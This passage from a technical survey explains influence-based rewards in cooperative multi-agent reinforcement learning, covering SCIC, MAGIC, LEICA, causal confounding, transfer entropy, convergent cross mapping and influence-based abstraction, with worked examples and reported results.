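Du, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, returned to the influence of individual agents. Their method, SCIC, measures how much agent $i$'s action could change agent $j$'s next state:

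$$\mathrm{CI}^{ij} = I(s_j'; a_i \mid s_i)$$

Agent $i$'s training reward is the team's reward plus a small multiple of its influence on all the others. SCIC draws $a_i$ uniformly from the possible actions, whereas EITI draws it from the agent's policy. In the earlier door example, if robot A can either hold the door open or leave it shut, its influence on a robot waiting there is one bit, however often A opens the door. Under EITI, the average was 0.47 bits when A opened the door 10% of the time.

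The score also does not depend on which action A then takes, so, like Pieroth and colleagues' impact sample, it cannot guide that choice. Du and colleagues describe the method as leading agents to states where they can affect others positively, but the formula does not test whether the effect is positive. It also covers only one step.

In simple two-dimensional tasks, agents trained with SCIC generally earned more than those trained with MADDPG, PMIC or the social influence reward. MADDPG is a standard algorithm that lets agents use each other's observations and actions during training. SCIC's lead was small with four predators, and it only matched PMIC when three agents had to space themselves along a line. The agents did significantly worse when Du and colleagues drew actions from stored experience instead of drawing them uniformly.

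### Concentrating influence on one target

Agents can also waste influence by spreading it too thinly. In Push-2-Box, two agents must push one of two boxes to a wall, and one agent alone barely moves a box. They get no reward until a box reaches the wall, so they must keep pushing the same box for many steps without any sign that it is worthwhile.

Park, Lee and Han (2025), in *Focusing Influence Mechanism for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, designed a reward for this kind of persistence. They treat the state as a list of numbers, such as each box's coordinates. For each number $s^d$, they use a learned model to predict how much it changes under the team's actual action, then subtract how much it would change if one agent acted at random. The sum over agents is the team's influence on that number:

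$$\mathrm{Inf}_t^d = \sum_i \Big( \big|\hat{s}_{t+1}^d(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t) - s_t^d\big| - \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{a}_i} \big|\hat{s}_{t+1}^d(s_t, \tilde{a}_i, \mathbf{a}_{-i}) - s_t^d\big| \Big)$$

A running total called a trace, $e_t^d = \gamma e_{t-1}^d + \mathrm{Inf}_t^d$, records how much influence the team has recently had on each number. The influence reward is

$$\sum_d w_d\, \mathrm{Inf}_t^d\, \max(e_{t-1}^d, 1)$$

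Suppose both agents push a box one cell, and an agent acting at random would have pushed the right way one time in five. The influence is then 0.8 per agent, or 1.6 in all. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and weights of 1, the agents earn 1.6, 2.6 and 5.1 for three successive steps of pushing the same box. If they switch to the other box for the third step, they earn only 1.6 for that step.

The weights $w_d$ favour numbers whose changes vary little under the agents' current behaviour. In Push-2-Box these are the box positions, since the agents' own positions change all the time. Only the full method solved the task, and removing either the trace or the weights made it fail. In StarCraft battles, the weights favoured the enemies' health, and the agents learned to concentrate their fire on one enemy after another. The full method also had the highest success rates across the StarCraft and football scenarios,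 although Park and colleagues tuned its settings on those scenarios and ran the other methods from their published code.

The weights are larger for things that are hard to change, which may not be the things the team should change. As the StarCraft agents trained, the weights on their own side's health also rose, because the agents were avoiding battle. Park and colleagues explain that these higher weights encouraged the agents to engage the enemy. But the formula uses the size of a change and ignores its direction, so the agents could earn reward for getting hurt. This may help in a game they can win only by fighting, but it may do harm in other settings.

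### MAGIC: comparing futures

MAGIC (Multi-step Advantage-Gated Interventional Causal MARL) looks further ahead and also checks whether the team is doing well. Yu and colleagues calculate each agent's reward as follows.

1. Take a moment from training, with state $s_t$ and joint action $\mathbf{a}_t$. The factual branch keeps agent $i$'s actual action. Each of $K$ counterfactual branches replaces it with another valid action and leaves everyone else's action unchanged.
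2. Use a learned model of the environment to predict $H$ steps of each branch. After the first step, all the agents follow their current policies in the predicted states, so teammates can react to what $i$ did.
3. In each predicted state, extract the features $z_j$ of every teammate $j$, such as its position, velocity or health. Measure the distance between the factual and counterfactual features, and average over branches, teammates and steps:

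$$\tilde{c}_i(t) = \frac{1}{H K (n-1)} \sum_{h,\,k} \; \sum_{j \neq i} \big\| z_j(\hat{s}^{\,f}_{t+h}) - z_j(\hat{s}^{\,k}_{t+h}) \big\|$$

4. Divide by a running standard deviation and cap the result at 5 to get the influence score $c_i(t)$.
5. Estimate the team's advantage from the environment reward alone:

$$A(t) = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

6. Standardise $A(t)$ against recent training data and convert it to a number between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, $\kappa(t) = 1/(1 + e^{-\bar{A}(t)})$. This is the advantage gate.
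7. Add the gated influence to the team's reward, $r_t + \lambda\, \kappa(t)\, c_i(t)$.

The main experiments use 64 counterfactual branches, three steps and $\lambda = 0.05$. With five agents, this requires about 960 model predictions for each moment of training. The trained agents act without these predictions.

Suppose giving way leaves b's features unchanged at the first step but moves them by 0.6 at the second and 1.2 at the third. The average change over the three steps is 0.6, while a one-step measure would be zero.

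The gate is 0.5 when the team's advantage is average, 0.73 when it is one standard deviation above average and 0.27 when it is one below. The gate reduces the reward for harmful influence but never makes that reward negative. An influence score of 4 when the advantage is one standard deviation below average gives a reward of $0.05 \times 0.27 \times 4 = 0.054$, more than the 0.037 for a score of 1 when the advantage is one standard deviation above.

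All agents also share the same gate value at a given step. If a third predator makes good progress towards the prey just as a disrupts b, the gate rises and a earns more for the disruption. For delayed benefits, the gate depends on the value estimate $V$. Giving way produces no immediate reward, so the gate becomes large only after training has raised $V$ for b's new position.

### How well it works

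Yu and colleagues tested MAGIC on three tasks from the Multi-Agent Particle Environment (MPE), a set of simple two-dimensional games, and on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), where each agent controls one unit in a battle. They also used one map from SMACv2, which randomises units and starting positions. They built MAGIC on MADDPG in MPE and on MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO, in StarCraft. The results are averages over five random seeds.

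| Task | Learner alone | PMIC | SCIC | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator Prey (return) | 34.1 | 44.6 | 45.4 | 57.6 |
| Cooperative Navigation (return) | −24.5 | −25.2 | −22.8 | −18.8 |
| Cooperative Competitive (return) | −2.3 | −1.2 | −1.1 | −0.7 |
| SMAC, five maps (win rate) | 78.4% | 74.4% | 83.3% | 89.9% |
| SMACv2, one map (win rate) | 47.5% | 44.3% | 52.4% | 66.5% |

MAGIC outperforms SCIC, the leading earlier method, by an average of 26.9% in MPE and 10.1% in StarCraft. The MPE figure averages gains of 26.9%, 17.5% and 36.4%, the last being a rise from −1.1 to −0.7. Percentage gains are not very informative when returns are near zero, but MAGIC's lead is much larger than the variation between seeds in two of the three tasks, and closer to it in Cooperative Competitive. In StarCraft, MAGIC's average win rate was 86.0%, compared with 78.1% for SCIC, with the largest gains on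 difficult maps. PMIC did worse than plain MAPPO on five of the six maps, although Li and colleagues had found that it improved a different learner in SMAC.

Yu and colleagues then removed parts of the method. The StarCraft column below covers three of the SMAC maps.

| Version | Predator Prey return | StarCraft win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full MAGIC | 57.6 | 88.8% |
| Without the gate | 47.3 | 84.4% |
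| With the gate, but only one step | 41.8 | 82.5% |
| Learner alone | 34.1 | 75.6% |

Both parts help, and the longer horizon helps more. In Predator Prey, the one-step version of MAGIC did worse than SCIC, which has no gate, so MAGIC's advantage there comes from looking ahead rather than from using distances in place of mutual information.

Looking too far ahead is harmful because the model's errors accumulate. The StarCraft win rate peaked with a three-step horizon, fell to 86.3% at five steps and was 68.2% at ten, lower than for the learner alone. At ten steps, the predicted differences were no better than chance at telling strong effects from weak ones. The best horizon also depends on how late the consequences arrive. When Yu and colleagues delayed the reward by four steps on one map, an eight-step horizon won 76.4% of games and a three-step horizon won 68.2%.

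The gate also reduces the harm from poor influence estimates. With heavy random noise in Predator Prey, MAGIC earned 22.8 with the gate and 14.2 without it, while the learner alone earned 21.4. Yu and colleagues also tried giving each agent its own gate, based on how much better its action was for the team than the alternatives. This should avoid rewarding an agent for a third predator's success, but it scored 55.9 in Predator Prey, slightly lower than the shared gate. Individual gates need estimates of how good each untaken action would have been, and errors in these may outweigh the benefit.

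### Other ways to choose what to reward

Some methods reward a teammate's delayed response without predicting whole futures. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) and *Influence-Salient Coordination Shaping for Scalable Cooperative MARL* both reward an action for making a teammate's follow-up within the next few steps more likely than it would be given the agents' observations alone. This allows for a teammate that has to change position before responding.

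A team may also influence its opponents through where its units stand. In *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Byeon and colleagues (2026) estimate how changes in a team's own state, such as these positions, affect the opponents' response one step later. They also measure how sensitive the team's expected return is to each change, because some changes affect the opponents without helping the team. The opponents react to the team but do not learn.

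*CARGO* (Teng, Li and Huang, 2026) considers self-driving cars merging onto a motorway. It multiplies one car's signed influence on another's action by that action's value to the team, whose reward is the sum of the rewards of all the cars the system controls. The product can be negative, so it can penalise harmful influence, whereas MAGIC's gate only reduces the reward.

### When agents' interests differ

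MAGIC's gate needs a single reward that defines what is good for everyone. Even in the Cooperative Competitive task, Yu and colleagues used one shared reward for the whole team they trained. If agents have separate rewards, someone has to decide whose advantage controls the gate.

Suppose each predator earns reward only for its own catches. Cutting across has an advantage of +5 for a and −8 for b, while giving way has an advantage of −2 for a and +8 for b. The table shows the input to each of four possible gates, where a higher input opens the gate further.

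| Gate based on | Cutting across | Giving way |
|---|---|---|
| a's advantage | +5 | −2 |
| b's advantage | −8 | +8 |
| The sum of both | −3 | +6 |
| The lower of the two | −8 | −2 |

A gate based on a's advantage encourages a to exploit b, which a's ordinary reward already does. A gate based on b's advantage encourages a to help b, but a must know or estimate b's rewards, and b can take the help without returning it. The third term of Kölle and colleagues' reward for messages works similarly. Shah and colleagues point out that empowerment also leaves open whose control an agent increases, a choice the social influence reward does not offer.

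Summing the two agents' rewards turns the problem back into a team task. It requires agent a to accept a loss for agent b's sake, and it assumes that the two rewards are in comparable units. If b's rewards were recorded on a scale ten times larger, a's losses would hardly count.

A gate based on the lower advantage protects both agents, but it discourages giving way as well as cutting across. The gate may be too strict if they hunt together often. If b gives way in return next time, both agents' totals are +6, ignoring discounting, and the gate would open. To predict that, a needs to know how b responds to being helped, and its estimate has to extend beyond the current hunt.

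## Telling influence from coincidence

Most influence measures compare probabilities, such as how likely robot B is to go when A stops and when A edges forward. If those probabilities come from the wrong kind of data, the score is wrong even though the formula is right. It helps to separate three quantities:

- Statistical dependence is how well agent $k$'s action predicts agent $j$'s action in a record of past behaviour.
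- The average effect of an intervention is how much $j$'s action probabilities would change, averaged over situations, if someone outside the game set $k$'s action.
- The counterfactual effect is how much they would change in one particular situation if $k$ had acted differently and everything else had stayed the same.

The social influence reward is meant to measure the counterfactual effect. Two small examples show how far apart these quantities can be.

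In the first case, someone tosses a fair coin each round, and $k$ and $j$ both see it. Each plays left on heads and right on tails. An observer who sees only the actions finds that they always match, so the actions share 1 bit of mutual information. But $k$ has no influence on $j$, because $j$ would follow the coin whatever $k$ did. If the observer also sees the coin and looks at the heads rounds and tails rounds separately, neither action varies within either group, and the mutual information falls to zero.

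This correction can also hide real influence. If $j$ could not see the coin and copied $k$ instead, the record would be the same and the mutual information given the coin would again be zero, even though $k$ would now completely control $j$'s action. We can tell the two cases apart from the record only if $k$ sometimes departs from the coin. If $k$ did so in one round in ten, the mutual information given the coin would be 0 bits when $j$ follows the coin and 0.47 bits when $j$ copies $k$.

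In the second example, $k$ and a third agent, $l$, each play 0 or 1 at random. Agent $j$ plays the exclusive-or of their actions, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The actions of any two agents share 0 bits of information, yet changing either $k$'s or $l$'s action flips $j$'s. An experimenter who set $k$'s action and recorded only $j$'s would find no average effect, because $j$ plays 1 half the time either way. The effect appears only if the experimenter also records $l$'s action.

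| Case | Dependence between $k$ and $j$ | Average effect of setting $k$'s action | Effect in one situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k$ and $j$ both follow the coin | 1 bit | None | None |
| $k$ follows the coin, $j$ copies $k$ | 1 bit | $j$ always follows | $j$'s action flips |
| $j$ plays the exclusive-or of $k$ and $l$ | 0 bits | None | $j$'s action flips |

Collecting more data does not solve the hidden-coin problem. *Discovering What You Can Control* (2026) proves that an agent's actions can share more information with something they do not affect than with something they do. In the paper's construction, a hidden signal $C$ affects both the agent's action and a variable $d$, while the action affects a state variable $s$ but not $d$. Suppose $C$ has variance 1, the action and $d$ each equal $C$ plus independent noise of variance 0.25, and $s$ equals half the action plus independent noise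 of variance 1. The action then shares 0.74 bits with $d$ and only 0.20 bits with $s$. An agent that used mutual information to identify what it controls would choose $d$, however precisely it estimated the two values.

### Causal diagrams for the influence reward

A causal diagram has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. In the hidden-coin example, arrows run from the coin to both actions. They form a backdoor path, a route from $k$'s action back to one of its causes and then forward to $j$'s action. An open backdoor path can make the two actions dependent even when neither influences the other, but conditioning on the coin blocks this one.

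In the basic version of the social influence reward, $j$'s action depends on $k$'s action, on what $j$ can see, and on $j$'s memory, which is the internal state of a recurrent network. Jaques and colleagues hold both $j$'s view and $j$'s memory fixed when measuring $k$'s influence, because a past event can make the two agents' actions match. For example, a whistle three steps ago might have told both agents to turn left now. Nothing in the current view reveals the whistle, but both agents remember it. With $j$'s memory fixed, a past event can no longer make the actions match, so any remaining dependence comes from $j$'s response to $k$.

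The diagram also shows why the influencer has to move first. If each agent could respond to the other's action in the same step, $k$'s action would depend on $j$'s, which would depend on $k$'s. Replacing $k$'s action would then have no clear result, because $j$'s response could change $k$'s action again. Having $k$ choose first removes the arrow from $j$ to $k$, but then $j$ cannot influence $k$.

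Measuring influence on the next step avoids the loop because every arrow then points forward in time. But it creates a new backdoor path, because the current state affects both $k$'s action and the next state, to which $j$ responds. Jaques and colleagues' model of other agents takes $k$'s view, $k$'s memory and $j$'s previous action as inputs. Agent $k$'s choice depends only on its view, its memory and a random draw from its policy, so once the view and memory are fixed, only the draw decides which action $k$ takes, much as in a randomised experiment.

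The next state must stay out of the model's inputs. $k$'s action affects $j$'s through that state, so holding it fixed would hide the influence. The next state is also a collider, a variable with more than one direct cause, and conditioning on a collider can make independent causes look related. In the exclusive-or example, $k$'s and $l$'s actions are independent, but anyone who knows $j$'s action can work out $l$'s from $k$'s.

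Counterfactual reasoning often requires guessing the values of hidden variables from what happened. Jaques and colleagues avoid this because they built the agents and can store everything that goes into each decision. An analyst who has only a log of other people's agents usually has to guess these values.

### Transfer entropy

When researchers have only time series, a common measure of influence is transfer entropy. The transfer entropy from $X$ to $Y$ is how much the past of $X$ improves a prediction of $Y$ that already uses $Y$'s own past:

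$$T_{X \to Y} = I(Y_t; X_{\mathrm{past}} \mid Y_{\mathrm{past}})$$

James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015) use two exclusive-or examples in *Information Flows?* to argue that transfer entropy does not measure the amount of information that flows from $X$ to $Y$, although people often read it that way.

In one example, $X$ is a series of random bits, and each value of $Y$ is the exclusive-or of the previous $X$ and the previous $Y$. The transfer entropy from $X$ to $Y$ is 1 bit, which is all the information $Y_t$ contains. But the past of $X$ alone does not help predict $Y_t$. If we start with $X$'s past and then add $Y$'s, $Y$'s past seems to supply the whole bit. The information comes from both together, so crediting it to $X$ alone overestimates the flow.

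In the other example, two random series determine a third, as $k$ and $l$ determine $j$ above. The transfer entropy from either series to the third is zero, which underestimates the influence. A variant called causation entropy also conditions on the remaining series. It gives 1 bit for each, so the total is 2 bits about a variable that contains only 1 bit.

James and colleagues explain that conditioning on a variable does not simply subtract its contribution. The information that two inputs $X_1$ and $X_2$ give about an output $Y$ has a redundant part $R$, which either input provides; unique parts $U_1$ and $U_2$, which only one input provides; and a synergistic part $S$, which appears only when both inputs are known. Then

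$$I(X_1; Y) = R + U_1, \qquad I(X_1; Y \mid X_2) = U_1 + S$$

Conditioning removes the redundant part and adds the synergistic part. In the hidden-coin example, $k$'s action and the coin predict $j$'s action equally well, so the whole bit is redundant and conditioning on the coin reduces the score from one to zero. In the exclusive-or example, the whole bit is synergistic, so conditioning on $l$'s action raises the score from zero to one.

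The unique part seems closest to what people mean by flow, but there was no widely accepted way to measure it when James and colleagues wrote. *Inter-Scale Information Flow as a Surrogate for Downward Causation* (2017) compares transfer entropy with a version that leaves synergy out. If the two are equal, the transfer entropy contains no synergy.

For an influence reward, this is mostly a problem of sharing credit. Agent $k$ can flip $j$'s action, so giving it a positive score is reasonable, but adding $k$'s score to $l$'s counts the same bit twice. Agent $k$ also cannot steer $j$ towards a particular action unless it can predict $l$'s action, which requires a model of $l$'s strategy.

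### Convergent cross mapping

Convergent cross mapping is another way to look for causes in time series, and Jaques and colleagues mention earlier work that used it to measure coordination between agents. If $x$ drives $y$, the history of $y$ should contain traces of $x$, so it should be possible to recover $x$ from $y$. Mønster, Fusaroli and colleagues (2016), in *Inferring causality from noisy time series data*, tested the method as follows:

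1. Plot each value of $y$ against the one before it, so that each moment becomes a point.
2. For each point, find the three nearest points from other moments.
3. Estimate $x$ as a weighted average of its values at those three moments.
4. Measure the correlation between the estimates and the true values of $x$, and repeat with more data. If the correlation rises and then levels off, conclude that $x$ drives $y$.

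The data came from two equations in which $x$ affected $y$ but $y$ never affected $x$. With weak coupling (0.05), the method worked, and the correlation levelled off at 0.71 for recovering $x$ from $y$ and at 0.10 for recovering $y$ from $x$. With a coupling of 0.2, both correlations were close to 1 almost at once, and the wrong direction looked stronger with fewer than about 100 data points. With a coupling of 2, the two series synchronised and both correlations were high. *Decomposing causality into its synergistic, unique, and redundant components* (2024) also reports that the method gets the direction wrong when strong coupling synchronises the variables.

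This is a serious limitation for studying teams, because agents that coordinate well may move almost in step. Randomness is another limitation. According to *Causal Discovery in Symmetric Dynamic Systems with Convergent Cross Mapping* (2025), the theory behind the method concerns deterministic systems, but learning agents usually draw their actions at random from a policy. When Mønster and colleagues added noise to $y$, the correlation fell roughly linearly until it no longer revealed the direction of influence. The standard method also tends to fail when a system oscillates, as two agents taking turns would, according to the review *Reverse-engineering biological networks from large data sets* (2017).

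Mønster and colleagues found that when the method gave the wrong direction, the correlations did not follow the expected curve as the amount of data grew, so a departure from that curve is a warning sign. They could also estimate the strength of the coupling by adding controlled amounts of noise, but this requires access to the system, and an analyst with that much access could often replace an agent's action directly.

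### Changes that no agent caused

A hidden common cause can also stay fixed for a whole episode. Suppose that some opponents always charge while others hold their ground, and a team has learned to back away from the ones that charge. In a log that omits the opponent's type, backing away predicts that the enemy will advance. A model trained on this log could wrongly infer that the team's retreat draws the enemy forward, when the opponent's script causes both.

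Kim and colleagues call such differences exogenous variability, because something outside the team sets them at the start of each episode. Their method, LEICA, first separates the parts of the state that the team's current action changes directly from the parts it doesn't. In their StarCraft-style battles, a unit's action immediately changes its own position and the enemy's health, while enemy positions change later, if at all. LEICA can learn this division by replacing one agent's action at a time in a predictive model and checking which parts of the predicted next state change.

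Each agent also infers the type of episode from its own history. The network that predicts the enemy's next movements receives this inference and the current state. It does not receive the team's current action, so it cannot attribute a movement already under way to that action. The action can still influence the enemy one step later, when the enemy reacts to the team's new positions.

LEICA then rewards each agent for changes in the directly affected parts of the state. Like Park and colleagues' method, it subtracts a baseline, but it uses the average change under the agent's own policy rather than the change from a random action. Suppose an enemy will lose 8 points of health to teammates' fire, and agent $i$ can take off 2 more by shooting, which it does half the time. Without a baseline, the agent would earn 10 for shooting and 8 for doing nothing. The baseline is 9, so it earns 1 for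 shooting and −1 for doing nothing.

Kim and colleagues tested LEICA in five battle scenarios, with up to 30 training configurations of opponent script and starting distance and up to 10 new ones. On average, LEICA won 78.2% of games in the training configurations and 59.5% in the new ones, while plain MAPPO won 61.0% and 34.5%. A version of MAPPO that inferred the type of episode but had no influence reward won 64.4% and 40.1%, so recognising the opponent explains only a small part of the gain. Some of the new configurations differed from training ones in only one setting.

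The next table comes from the medium-sized set of configurations, with a division of the state that Kim and colleagues chose by hand.

| Version | Training configurations | New configurations |
|---|---|---|
| Full LEICA | 76.0% | 56.5% |
| 10% of state variables in the wrong group | 65.4% | 39.1% |
| 50% in the wrong group | 55.6% | 22.7% |
| No influence reward | 59.4% | 28.1% |
| Influence reward without the subtraction | 29.2% | 17.0% |
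| Plain MAPPO | 53.7% | 19.7% |

Without the subtraction, the influence reward was worse than no influence reward. The unsubtracted reward probably drew agents to places where a lot was happening, whether or not they contributed. However, win rates are only indirect evidence that LEICA correctly identifies the causes of changes. Removing the subtraction also changes the size and sign of the reward, which could disrupt training by itself.

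### Errors in the learned model

Even with the right variables, a learned model can predict the wrong response. For the social influence reward, the formula itself limits the damage. The marginal policy includes $j$'s response to $k$'s actual action, weighted by how often $k$ takes that action, so $k$'s influence on one agent cannot exceed

$$\log_2 \frac{1}{\pi_k(a_k \mid s)}$$

An action that $k$ takes half the time can score at most 1 bit, however bad the model is, while one that $k$ takes 1% of the time can score up to 6.6 bits. Errors can therefore be largest for rare actions, which are also the ones the model has the least data on.

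Small samples tend to inflate influence scores even when no model is used to estimate them. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) measures influence in teams of language-model agents by returning to the same point in a conversation, inserting different actions and recording what follows. This avoids hidden common causes because the history is identical each time. But its estimate of mutual information is too high on average. If five actions were each replayed four times, and the task succeeded half the time whichever action the agent took, the estimate would average about 0.18 bits, although the true value is zero.

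Bounds are available for some other scores. Like the bound on total impact measurement, the one that Yu and colleagues prove for MAGIC depends on the size of the model's errors. Before scaling and capping, the estimated score $\hat{c}_i$ differs from the true score $\tilde{c}_i$ by at most

$$|\hat{c}_i - \tilde{c}_i| \le \frac{L}{HK} \sum_{h,\,k} \big(\epsilon_h^{f} + \epsilon_h^{k}\big)$$

where $\epsilon_h^{f}$ and $\epsilon_h^{k}$ are the errors in the predicted state after $h$ steps, for the actual action and for the $k$th alternative, and $L$ limits how much a state error can change a teammate's features. If $L$ is 1 and every prediction is off by at most 0.1, the score is within 0.2 of the truth. It may be much closer, because an error that shifts both futures equally cancels out.

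$\epsilon_h^{k}$ concerns futures that never happened, so it cannot be measured from ordinary data. Yu and colleagues could measure it in a simulator. After three steps, the mean squared error was 0.031 on ordinary futures and 0.039 on futures with a replaced action. After ten steps, the errors were 0.228 and 0.345. A model that predicts logged behaviour well may therefore be noticeably worse at the comparisons used to compute an influence score. On one StarCraft map, training the model for only a fifth as many passes through the data cut MAGIC's win rate from 95.6% to 86.8%, below plain MAPPO's 90.5%.

 

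The bound also assumes that both futures contain the same random events. If a gust of wind pushed a teammate in one simulated future but not in the other, the difference would count as influence. If the teammate moves along a line, independent random pushes with a standard deviation of 1 would make its two positions differ by about 1.13 on average, even if the agent's action had no effect.

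## Replacing other agents' policies by a summary of their influence

Most of the measures so far describe outgoing influence, but incoming influence matters more for planning. To find a best response, an agent has to predict how the others will affect it, which sometimes requires much less than a model of their policies.

*About 'Influence'* (Oliehoek, Congeduti and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a waiter on a first shift. The waiter has to anticipate when the cook will finish a dish, but doesn't need to understand how the cook prepares it. Policy reconstruction would try to predict what the cook does in every situation, but the waiter can plan the evening with only a forecast of when the dishes will be ready.

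Influence-based abstraction, which dates from 2012, lets an agent plan with a summary of the other agents' influence in place of their policies. *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling, 2019) gives a complete proof that the agent loses no reward by doing so.

### Local models and influence points

If the other agents' policies are fixed and known, the direct way to find a best response is to plan with a model of the whole environment. This model must also include everything the other agents have seen and done, because their policies depend on it. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with time, so the model soon becomes too large to use.

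Influence-based abstraction replaces it with a smaller model, using four concepts:

- The local model contains the variables the agent keeps. These must include everything that directly affects its observations and rewards.
- An influence source is a variable or action outside the local model that directly affects something inside it.
- An influence destination is a variable inside the local model that a source directly affects.
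- A d-separating set is a part of the agent's local history that is enough for predicting the sources. Once the agent knows this part, the rest of its local history doesn't improve the prediction.

For the waiter, the destination is whether a dish is on the counter, and the source is the cook putting it there. The cook's recipe and mood affect the waiter only through that source. A d-separating set might contain when the waiter handed in the orders, but not what the customers were wearing.

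The influence point is the probability distribution of the sources at each step, given the d-separating set $D^t$ and the others' policies:

$$I^t(u^t \mid D^t) = P(u^t \mid D^t, \pi_{-i})$$

where $u^t$ stands for the values of the sources at time $t$. The agent uses it to predict its next local state $x^{t+1}$ from its current local state and action:

$$P(x^{t+1} \mid x^t, D^t, a_i^t) = \sum_{u^t} P(x^{t+1} \mid x^t, a_i^t, u^t)\, I^t(u^t \mid D^t)$$

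This resembles the earlier formula that treats fixed opponents as part of the environment, except that the average is over the sources instead of all the other agents' actions.

If several sources influence an agent at once, the agent needs their joint distribution. Suppose a distant traffic light sends a car into either the north lane or the east lane of a junction, each half the time. Treating the two lanes as independent, each with a 50% chance of a car, would give a 25% chance of cars in both lanes, which never happens.

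The agent's outgoing influence can also return to it as incoming influence. Cars that leave a junction may affect the lights elsewhere and so change how many cars arrive later. The d-separating set must then include the record of departing cars, and the influence point's forecast of arrivals depends on that record.

### Why the agent loses nothing

The main theorem concerns problems with a finite number of steps. If the agent plans in the local model with the exact influence point, it can expect the same return as from a best response to the others' full policies:

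$$V_i\big(I(\pi_{-i})\big) = V_i(\pi_{-i})$$

The proof starts from the definition of the d-separating set. Given this set, the rest of the local history doesn't change the forecast of the sources, so the local model and the full model give the same probabilities for the next local state. Observations and rewards depend only on local variables, so they are also the same in both models.

Oliehoek and colleagues then work backwards from the last step. Only the immediate reward counts there, so each action has the same value in both models. At any earlier step, an action's value is its expected reward plus the expected value of what follows. If the values at the next step are the same in both models, the values at this step are therefore the same too, and so are the best actions.

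An influence point is thus a complete summary of the others' policies for an agent that only wants a best response. It may be useless for other purposes. For example, it needn't contain the others' rewards, so an agent could not use it to tell whether its actions were helping or harming them.

### The Mars rover

In one of the standard test problems, a rover must reach a goal on Mars. A satellite can send it a route plan that makes travel easier, but the satellite also has to manage its battery and may have other rovers to serve. The influence source is the satellite's action, and the influence destination is the variable recording whether the rover has a plan. The d-separating set is the history of this variable. Because the plan stays available once it arrives, that history reduces to whether the plan has arrived and, if so, when.

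Suppose the satellite decides at each of five steps whether to send the plan, and gets one binary observation between decisions, such as whether another rover has asked for help. It may face $1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31$ observation histories. With two actions available after each, it has $2^{31}$, or about 2.1 billion, deterministic policies. The rover needs only a distribution over six outcomes, since the plan either arrives at one of the five steps or never arrives.

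Very different policies can produce the same distribution. Suppose each step has an independent 1/2 chance of bringing a request for help, and two satellites both wait at the first step. One then sends the plan as soon as a step passes without a request, and the other sends it as soon as there is a request. Either way, the plan arrives at steps two to five with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, and never arrives with probability 1/16.

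Now suppose the rover faces a crossing that earns it 10 if it succeeds. It succeeds with probability 0.9 if it has a plan and 0.6 if it doesn't, and each step of waiting costs 1. If it crosses at once without a plan, its expected reward is 6. If the plan arrives at the next step with probability $p$, waiting for one step and then crossing has an expected reward of

$$-1 + 9p + 6(1 - p) = 5 + 3p$$

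so waiting is better when $p$ is above one third. After the first step, $p$ is one half with either satellite, and the rover should wait. A strategy model that distinguished the two satellites would not change its decision.

The distinction would matter if the rover could ask for help itself. The d-separating set would then include its requests, and a request would make one satellite more likely to provide a plan and the other less likely. So whether two policies have the same influence on an agent depends on what that agent can do.

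The local model is also much smaller. If there are 100 locations and the satellite can see whether its battery is high or low, the full model has 102,400 states at the fifth step, and the local model has 600. Calculating the influence from the satellite's policy still requires tracking 512 combinations of battery level and satellite history at that step. This number quadruples with every further step, but it doesn't depend on the number of locations. If the satellite follows a simple rule with only a few internal states, the calculation stays small.

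### When the summary is not small

The method can also make a problem larger. In House Search, two robots look for an object in a house, and each learns immediately if the other has found it. For the second robot, the source is the first robot's location. If nobody has found the object, the first robot probably hasn't searched the right room, but how much this reveals about its location depends on where the object is and where the second robot has been. The d-separating set therefore contains the full histories of the object's location, the second robot's location and whether anyone has found the object.

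With ten rooms, the full model has about 82 billion states at stage 4, and the basic local model has 320 billion. If the object stays put and the robots' movements never fail, the full model can be simplified to about 3.1 million states and the local model to 15,360. But working out the influence then takes roughly 6.6 million calculations, so much of the saving may disappear.

Exact influence is generally intractable to compute, because the number of possible local histories usually grows exponentially with time and the forecast for each can itself be a hard inference problem. The abstraction saves computation when an agent's surroundings affect it through a few variables and the agent needs to remember little to predict them.

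An influence point is also valid only for the policies that produced it, so if the satellite adopts a new policy, the rover needs a new influence point. Oliehoek and colleagues note that a fixed policy can be a learning algorithm, because a policy may be any rule that maps past observations and actions to new actions. The theorem still holds in that case, but the rover would have to know the learning algorithm, and its influence point would have to account for everything the rover had done that affected what the satellite learned.

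### Searching influences instead of policies

When a planner controls all the agents, it can choose how they should influence each other before it chooses their policies. This is called influence search, and *Loss Bounds for Approximate Influence-Based Abstraction* (Congeduti, Mey and Oliehoek, 2020) outlines how it works. The planner proposes an influence point for every agent. Each agent then finds its best policy given the influence it will receive, considering only policies that have the proposed influence on the others. The planner compares the results and tries other proposals.

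In the rover example with random requests, the satellite's 2.1 billion deterministic policies produce only 202 different distributions of the plan's arrival. Some of this reduction is trivial, because half of the policies send the plan at the first step and differ only in what the satellite would do afterwards. For each of the 202 distributions, the satellite can choose whichever policy best suits its other tasks.

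The reduction is even greater when agents barely interact. In an example from Oliehoek and colleagues, two rovers pass on opposite sides of a canyon. If both photograph it, the pictures can be combined into a better 3D model, so they are worth more together than separately. Neither rover affects the other's movements, so all each needs to know about the other's policy is the probability that it will take its picture.

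Stefan Witwicki and others reported in 2012 that influence search took much less computation than searching joint policies. But these methods cover only restricted classes of cooperative problems. When Oliehoek and colleagues wrote, nobody had extended them to cooperative problems in general, or to finding Nash equilibria among agents with separate interests.

### Learning the influence

If computing the exact influence takes too much computation, an agent can learn an approximation. Congeduti and colleagues run the full simulator a limited number of times while the agent acts at random, and record the agent's local history and the values of the influence sources. They train a neural network to predict the sources from the history, then let the agent plan in a local model that uses these predictions. The agent needs the slow full simulator only to collect the training data.

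They also prove a limit on how much reward the agent can lose because of prediction errors:

$$V^* - V^{\hat{\pi}} \le 2H^2 R_{\max} \max_{t,\,D^t} \big\| I^t(\,\cdot \mid D^t) - \hat{I}^t(\,\cdot \mid D^t) \big\|_1$$

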